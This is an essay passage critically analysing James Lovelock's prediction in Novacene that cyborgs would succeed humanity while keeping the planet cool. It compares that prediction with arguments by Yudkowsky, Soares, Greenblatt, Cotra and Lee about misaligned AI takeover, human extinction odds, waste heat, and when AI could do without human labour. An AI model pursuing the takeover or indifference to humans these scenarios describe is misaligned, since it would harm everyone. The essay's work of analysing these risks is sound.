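The cooling argument was fairly new. In 2015 Lovelock told Newsweek that computers might become a form of life able to "destroy us, our carbon life forms, and inherit the Earth". He thought this unlikely because he believed real intelligence needs intuition and computers are entirely rational. He also expected people to merge with machines, and counted himself as an early case because he had a pacemaker. By 2019 he had largely abandoned both reasons for thinking humans would be safe, so he needed another. He now thought AlphaZero had a kind of intuition, and he expected cyborgs to form a separate kingdom of life.

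He had also told Newsweek that silicon-based life might tolerate more heat than carbon-based life, and so might keep life on Earth going for another 500 million or even a billion years. On this view, electronic life could survive without a cool planet.

He went further in an interview with Decca Aitkenhead for the Guardian, published on 30 September 2016. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientist Who Created ‘Gaia Theory’ Isn’t Worried About Global Warming* quotes him as saying that robots would have taken over by the end of the century, though he had "no idea" whether they would do it "peacefully or otherwise". He said they would not "give a fourpenny fuck about the temperature", because the change would seem slow to them and they could stand a lot of it. The world they would find comfortable would be "wildly different" from ours.

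This is almost the reverse of what he told interviewers three years later. In 2016 he thought humans and robots did not need the same climate, and he made no promise of peace. By 2019 he was confident of peace because he thought they did need the same climate. He had used the subjective-time argument in 2016 to explain why the robots would be indifferent. He repeated it in the Discover interview, apparently without noticing that it now counted against him.

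The change was not complete, however. He also told Aitkenhead that the robots would want "a safe platform to live in" and so would not want Gaia "messed about too much". That is close to the book's argument about runaway heating. The two positions are compatible if cyborgs tolerate high temperatures but still need a planet that doesn't turn into Venus. This is probably the most defensible version of his view, but humans would gain very little from it, since the machines could allow any warming that killed us but left them unharmed.

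Another reason for some caution about the Guardian interview is that climate scientists quoted in Science Feedback's *Analysis of "James Lovelock"* found several of his statements about carbon dioxide and climate models plainly wrong. One of them, Ken Caldeira, remarked that many creative people are better at having ideas than at filtering them.

### Useful, or cared about

Lovelock's second reason for expecting cyborgs to keep people did not depend on the climate. He told Science Focus that people like plants and visit Kew Gardens to look at them, even though plants are so slow, and that cyborgs might feel the same about us. In the book he imagines their scientists exhibiting collections of live humans.

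In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares see the same two possibilities, arguing that humans would survive only if they stayed useful to the AI or if it cared about them. Horses lost most of their usefulness to the car, and their numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people are fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to find better uses for our matter and energy, and think it is unlikely to care about us even slightly if developers race to build it. Lovelock's comparison with plants has the same problem as the horse comparison, because people who enjoy Kew Gardens have also cleared a great deal of forest.

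Soares made the broader case in a podcast interview with The Great Simplification (2025). He imagined AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, a figure Lovelock also often used, copying themselves and building their own infrastructure. They could endanger humans without hating them, he said, because most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world and humans can survive in only a narrow range of conditions.

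Heat is one way this could happen. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* reports Yudkowsky's warning that if AI's power plants and computing centres expanded without limit, their waste heat would leave humans "cooked in a very literal sense". With the greenhouse effect unchanged, raising the Earth's average temperature from 15°C to 47°C would take extra heat equal to about 52% of what the planet now absorbs from the Sun. That is about 63,000 terawatts, or some 3,000 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach that level in about 85 years. Even if cyborgs stopped before they wrecked their own planet, as Lovelock could fairly answer, people would be in trouble well before the cyborgs had to stop, and the cyborgs would have caused the heat that he was relying on them to prevent.

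Ryan Greenblatt takes a middle position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control, so even very slight concern might be enough. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at around 25%. The disagreement is mainly about how likely the AIs are to have that slight concern. Greenblatt guesses about 85%, while one commenter on his post could not go above 10–15%.

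Greenblatt's view is the closest of these to Lovelock's, and it suggests that Lovelock relied on the wrong argument. Kew Gardens survives because people care about it a little and can easily maintain it. But Greenblatt points out that AIs with only slight concern for humans might keep them in a shelter while boiling the oceans. Humans would then outlive Gaia, a possibility Lovelock never considered.

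### Hands before minds

A stronger reason than temperature for AI to need people, at least for a while, is that people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories it depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robotics for years, debate when AI could maintain and expand all of this if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years.

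Lee thinks AI would need humans because robots' hands are clumsy, their parts wear out, and chip factories rely heavily on knowledge that nobody has written down. He can imagine an AI that makes all the important decisions while tens of millions of people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough. Either way, humans would contribute physical work, which is the opposite of what Lovelock told Science Focus.

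This fits the book's qualification that cyborgs will need us "initially at least". Mustoe, in *Book review of Novacene*, noticed that towards the end of the book Lovelock hesitates over whether AI could survive without humans. The hesitation makes sense if the machines need us for labour, because they would need us less as robots improved. In that case, the peace would last for decades at most, unless the machines had another reason to keep it.

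### Weapons

The critic Steven Poole raised a more immediate danger, an AI that controls power grids and weapons. Such a system could kill a great many people through a mistake or a badly chosen goal, even if it were not hyperintelligent and still depended on people for its electricity. Lovelock's argument, even if sound, applies only to cyborgs that understand their own long-term interests and act on them, so it would not cover a system like AlphaZero, which understood nothing about the climate.

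The Economist reports that Lovelock considered work on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, both foolish and deadly. This was his one firm warning about AI, and *Novacene* has a chapter called "Thinking Weapons" shortly before "Our Place in Their World". The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his promise that Gaia would keep the peace, because if a shared need for a cool planet were enough to prevent a war, giving the machines weapons would be fairly safe.

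## What he expected for humanity and the Earth

Lovelock expected inorganic life to replace organic life in two stages. In the passage of *Novacene* that Nautilus published, he hopes that organic life, including people, can enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage, when humans survive as a slow and not very important species. In the second stage, organic life dies out and electronic life has the planet to itself. Most journalists who wrote about him in the summer of 2019 described only the first stage.

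### Living like plants

Lovelock usually pictured the first stage as a visit to a garden. He mentioned Kew to BBC Science Focus, and he told Powell that cyborgs need not find us dull, since people take their children to see a great arboretum. When Powell asked what living in a world run by cyborgs would be like, Lovelock said he had tried to imagine it, because it would have helped the book, but had failed. He compared the attempt to a dog trying to understand a genius. In the book the dog is a much-loved pet, and he suggests that thinking of ourselves this way may be our best option.

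The comparisons to a pet and an arboretum are less comforting than he made them sound. A pet's owner decides whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. An arboretum keeps a few specimens of each species, whereas eight billion people now run their own lives. *Gaia, Cyborgs, and the Novacene* (Höller, 2021) quotes a version from the book that leaves humans more room, in which electronic life forms a second biosphere alongside the present one.

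### The death of organic life

Powell's article for NBC gives the fullest account of the second stage. In his paraphrase, cyborgs would not need oxygen or water, so they might replace carbon-based life with plants that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries. With most green plants gone, oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn brown. Powell then quotes the book: "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die."

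Some of the science here is wrong. If photosynthesis stopped and every living thing and all the carbon in the soil rotted, the decay would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. Reactions with rock would take millions of years to remove the rest. People would starve long before they ran short of oxygen, unless the cyborgs removed it on purpose, perhaps because it corrodes metal. Losing oxygen would not turn the sky brown either, since nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, also scatters blue light.

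The electronic plants also undermine Lovelock's argument that cyborgs would keep organic life to cool the planet. Solar panels are darker than most vegetation and don't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so cyborgs who replaced the forests with them would already have found another way to keep cool. They would then no longer need organic life for cooling, and people would lose Lovelock's reassurance when they most needed it.

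Because Appleyard reworked the book's prose, it is worth separating what Lovelock said aloud from what journalists took from the book:

| Piece | Lovelock's spoken words on humanity's future | Does it reach the second stage? |
|---|---|---|
| BBC Science Focus | Kew Gardens; cyborgs would keep the status quo "for a fair time" | No, though they might eventually move elsewhere |
| Appleyard's profile | Humans "maintained, tolerated" | No |
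| Highfield | None; he paraphrases the book | No |
| The Economist | None; it quotes the book on exhibiting humans | No |
| Mossman | Humans are not evolution's end-point | Partly: battery trees, but no death of organic life |
| Powell, Discover | The arboretum; the dog and the genius | Only in Powell's introduction |
| Powell, NBC News | The arboretum; the dog and the genius | Yes, in paraphrase and a quotation from the book |

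None of these pieces quotes Lovelock saying that cyborgs will end organic life. He comes closest with Mossman, who describes Lovelock's vision of animals grazing on solar-powered plants while batteries hang from the trees like fruit. Lovelock laughed and said, "Well, why not?"

The second stage was probably not Appleyard's invention, because Lovelock had talked about the end of humanity before Appleyard worked on the book. Griffin reports that on the Today programme in August 2018, Lovelock said that if climate disasters came, it might be because humans had "had our time". Asked what he meant, he made clear that humanity's time could be up. Once the climate had removed people, new forms of life based on AI could live on the changed planet. A year later he expected the cyborgs to arrive early enough to cool the planet, so that humans could live on in retirement.

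### Why he did not mind

Lovelock saw the change as the latest step in a long history of life's use of sunlight. More than three billion years ago, bacteria began to store the Sun's energy through photosynthesis. Newcomen's engine later gave people access to much more coal, which is stored sunlight, to use for work. He expected cyborgs to turn sunlight directly into information in the Novacene. However, he told Mossman that humanity's own role had been to "convert sunlight into information". The two accounts are consistent if people began this conversion with their science and computers, and cyborgs will do it better.

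Lovelock meant the phrase fairly literally. He thought the bit, the basic unit of information, was the fundamental particle of the universe, and that the final aim of intelligent life might be to turn the whole cosmos into information. Taken literally, the phrase is bad physics. A solar-powered computer ends up turning the energy into heat, and a disk full of random digits holds as many bits as one full of astronomy. Crist, in her essay for the London Review of Books, cites the scholar Bruce Clarke, who objects that Lovelock's view treats information as a substance when it is a pattern. If Clarke is right, producing more information is an achievement only if someone understands it.

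Lovelock also cared most about understanding, which he believed had arisen only on Earth. He told BBC Science Focus that evolution had needed 3.7 billion years to produce a creature capable of it, which he called almost a third of the age of the cosmos (it is a little over a quarter). He thought it had also needed so much luck that there had not been time for it to happen twice. In the book he adds the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens, "Where are they?" He argues that an earlier species like ours would have built its own cyborgs, and that astronomers would by now see signs of them everywhere.

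Fermi's question is hard to answer, but the argument from time is weak. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so life on any planets around them could have had a long head start. One planet's history is also weak evidence of how long evolution usually takes. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, told Powell that most advanced intelligence in the universe is probably synthetic already. If so, the cosmos can be understood without humans or their successors, and Lovelock's main consolation is much weaker. If Lovelock was right that humans are alone, the handover is much riskier than he made it sound, because nobody would be aware of the universe if the cyborgs could calculate but not experience anything.

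He also thought that extinction was normal. When Prospect asked whether humanity was doomed, he replied that anyone who believes in Darwin must think all species are doomed, since they are "obliged to evolve and change". Although he was telling readers to welcome the change, he added that we like to think it will be for the better, "but who can be sure of this?"

When BBC Science Focus asked whether being the source of the cosmos's intelligence would give humans a sense of meaning, Lovelock called it "sheer hubris" to think about such things and said that life was to be enjoyed. Yet he had offered readers this kind of meaning in *Novacene*. He told them that they had played their part, and compared them to the first photosynthesisers, which prepared the way for everything that came later.

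### Save humanity or replace it?

The Economist announced in its headline that cyborgs would save humanity, and NBC announced in its own that they would replace humans. Each headline fits one of Lovelock's stages. The Economist warned that people might become "pets and play-things", but it left out the death of organic life and presented the Novacene as something to welcome. Powell, who described both stages, found Lovelock's conclusions "at once optimistic and deeply disturbing". In his Noema essay, Appleyard quotes a critic who had never read "a jauntier book" about AI taking over the world. Some of the jauntiness may be Appleyard's, but Lovelock seems to have been just as cheerful in person.

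Crist writes in the London Review of Books that Lovelock can seem "sanguine about the prospect of vast human suffering". She argues that he treats climate collapse as a natural stage of evolution and so never has to consider who caused it or who will suffer from it, which "leaves no room for justice". He also never considers that people might cut emissions fast enough to save their civilisations.

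Her objection applies at least as strongly to the second stage. If cyborgs let everyone starve and then came to understand the universe perfectly, their understanding would not help the people who had starved. A person can agree with Lovelock that intelligence is precious and still think people matter for other reasons, including their wish to go on living. Most of what he said about evolution supports his prediction that cyborgs will succeed us but does not show that this would be good.

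The closest the book comes to a reply is that cyborgs will not grieve for us, just as we do not mourn our ancestor species. This does little to address the main worry, which is what would happen to the people. A species can end without anyone dying early, if each generation differs slightly from the one before until the descendants count as something new. Removing the green plants, however, would cause a famine. Lovelock describes both as evolution, which obscures this difference.

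He still cared what happened to people. When BBC Science Focus asked about the planet's future, he said he was "a bit worried", because he had many grandchildren and great-grandchildren and things could be "very dodgy in the intervening periods". In the book he calls the end of biological life something to be sad about as well as proud of. He also asks how people should plan their diplomacy with the cyborgs to secure a human retirement, and admits that science cannot solve this. He would have had no reason to raise the question if he thought the survival of intelligence fully made up for the loss of people. But he never explained what people could offer in such negotiations, or what they should do if the cyborgs refused.

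### Asteroids, carbon and nuclear power

Lovelock also worried about nearer dangers. One was an asteroid strike, though the chance of one like that which killed the dinosaurs is only about one in a million in any given century. Another was global warming, which was already happening.

He told Appleyard that people should replace fossil fuels "almost immediately", because keeping the Earth cool would delay the point at which the Sun makes it uninhabitable. The harm that warming will do to people this century is a much better reason, since cutting emissions now would hardly affect that date. Natural processes will remove most of the extra carbon dioxide within several hundred thousand years, and the Sun will take hundreds of millions of years to become a threat.

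Lovelock thought money was the obstacle to stopping global warming. In the Idries Shah Foundation's *ISF interview with James Lovelock*, he said that people could stop it tomorrow if they wanted to. But almost everyone who works has a pension, he said, and pension funds have invested so heavily in carbon industries that closing those industries would be an economic disaster and cost politicians votes.

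He wanted nuclear power instead, which he described to Appleyard as safe and "very reasonable, cheap fuel". In the book he calls the reluctance to use it "auto-genocide". Nuclear power does cause far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity. But several recent reactors in Europe and the United States have cost billions more than planned and opened years late, so their electricity has not been cheap.

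Lovelock's view on whether people could cool the planet by geoengineering without help is less clear. Mossman paraphrases him as saying that humans are "possibly just too dumb" to manage it, but he told BBC Science Focus it was "conceivable that we could do it ourselves". According to Highfield, he and Chris Rapley, a former director of the Science Museum, had already proposed pumping cold water up from the deep ocean to fertilise blooms of algae, which would absorb carbon. Still, his low opinion of human ability was long-standing. *In the media*, a page on his website, lists a 2010 Guardian interview headlined "Humans are too stupid to prevent climate change".

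Lovelock had changed his mind several times about how bad global warming would be. In 2006 he predicted in *The Revenge of Gaia* that "only a handful of the teeming billions now alive will survive", which Scientific American's *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career* cites. In 2012 he admitted he had been "alarmist", and in a 2014 book he suggested that people could live with the warming. The Spectator Australia's *The green giant* (2017) lists among his opinions that environmentalism had gone too far and that the planet would not end any time soon, but by August 2018 he was alarmed again.

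Lovelock told the Idries Shah Foundation that a scientist should try to destroy his own theory, and he did change his views on climate. But the evidence that people were warming the planet grew steadily throughout these years, so it does not explain why his alarm fell and then rose again. His support for nuclear power varied much less.

### From cyborgs to hornets

Lovelock kept giving interviews after his centenary, and cyborgs gradually became less important in them. In *A world redrawn*, a telephone interview with the news agency AFP in June 2020 (Hood, 2020), he said that climate change was more dangerous than almost any disease, and that if people did nothing about it, "we will find ourselves removed from the planet". To gain time, he favoured a giant sunshade in orbit around the Sun, which in Hood's account people could put there without cyborgs. He was hopeful that humanity would not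 return to its old emissions after the pandemic, but it did within about two years.

A month later, in the Guardian interview *The biosphere and I are both in the last 1% of our lives*, he said that he and the biosphere had little time left. If life is about four billion years old, a last 1% would give it about 40 million more years, far less than the several hundred million he had given in BBC Science Focus the summer before. According to Plant, in *Lovelock at 101*, Lovelock was by then working on a book about human evolution.

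When Appleyard, writing for Noema, asked him where things now stood with the Novacene, Lovelock replied that people might evolve into a nest animal, living in cities as hornets live in nests, and become "a thoughtful, happy and intelligent species". He also suggested that humans, like octopuses and squid, might take to the water, which could carry the weight of a larger brain. In *From Gaia To The Wired Hive*, Noema's editors took the nests to be the cyborgs', but in Appleyard's quotation Lovelock says "we", meaning people. Appleyard also paraphrases him as saying that the period after the Novacene need not be catastrophic for humans. This is much more hopeful than Lovelock's book, in which organic life probably dies.

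Lovelock had not given up on the idea of cyborgs. In a July 2021 email, he told Höller that they did not exist yet, unless someone like DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had made them. He still thought people could have a relationship with them, as people do with plants. In another email that August, he called for a smaller carbon industry and said we needed "time and energy to clean up the mess we have made".

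Lovelock's last major statement on the subject was *Beware* (Lovelock, 2021), an opinion piece published in the Guardian as the Glasgow climate conference began. He dictated it to Jonathan Watts, the paper's environment editor, who later wrote the biography *The Many Lives of James Lovelock*. In it he calls for more nuclear power, an end to the destruction of tropical forests and an effort on the scale of a war economy. He warns that otherwise the rest of life may unintentionally move the Earth into a state where "humans may no longer be welcome". He suggests that Covid-19 may have been Gaia's first attempt to correct the problem, and that the next could be worse. He does not mention cyborgs, either as successors or as rescuers. He died the following summer, on his 103rd birthday.
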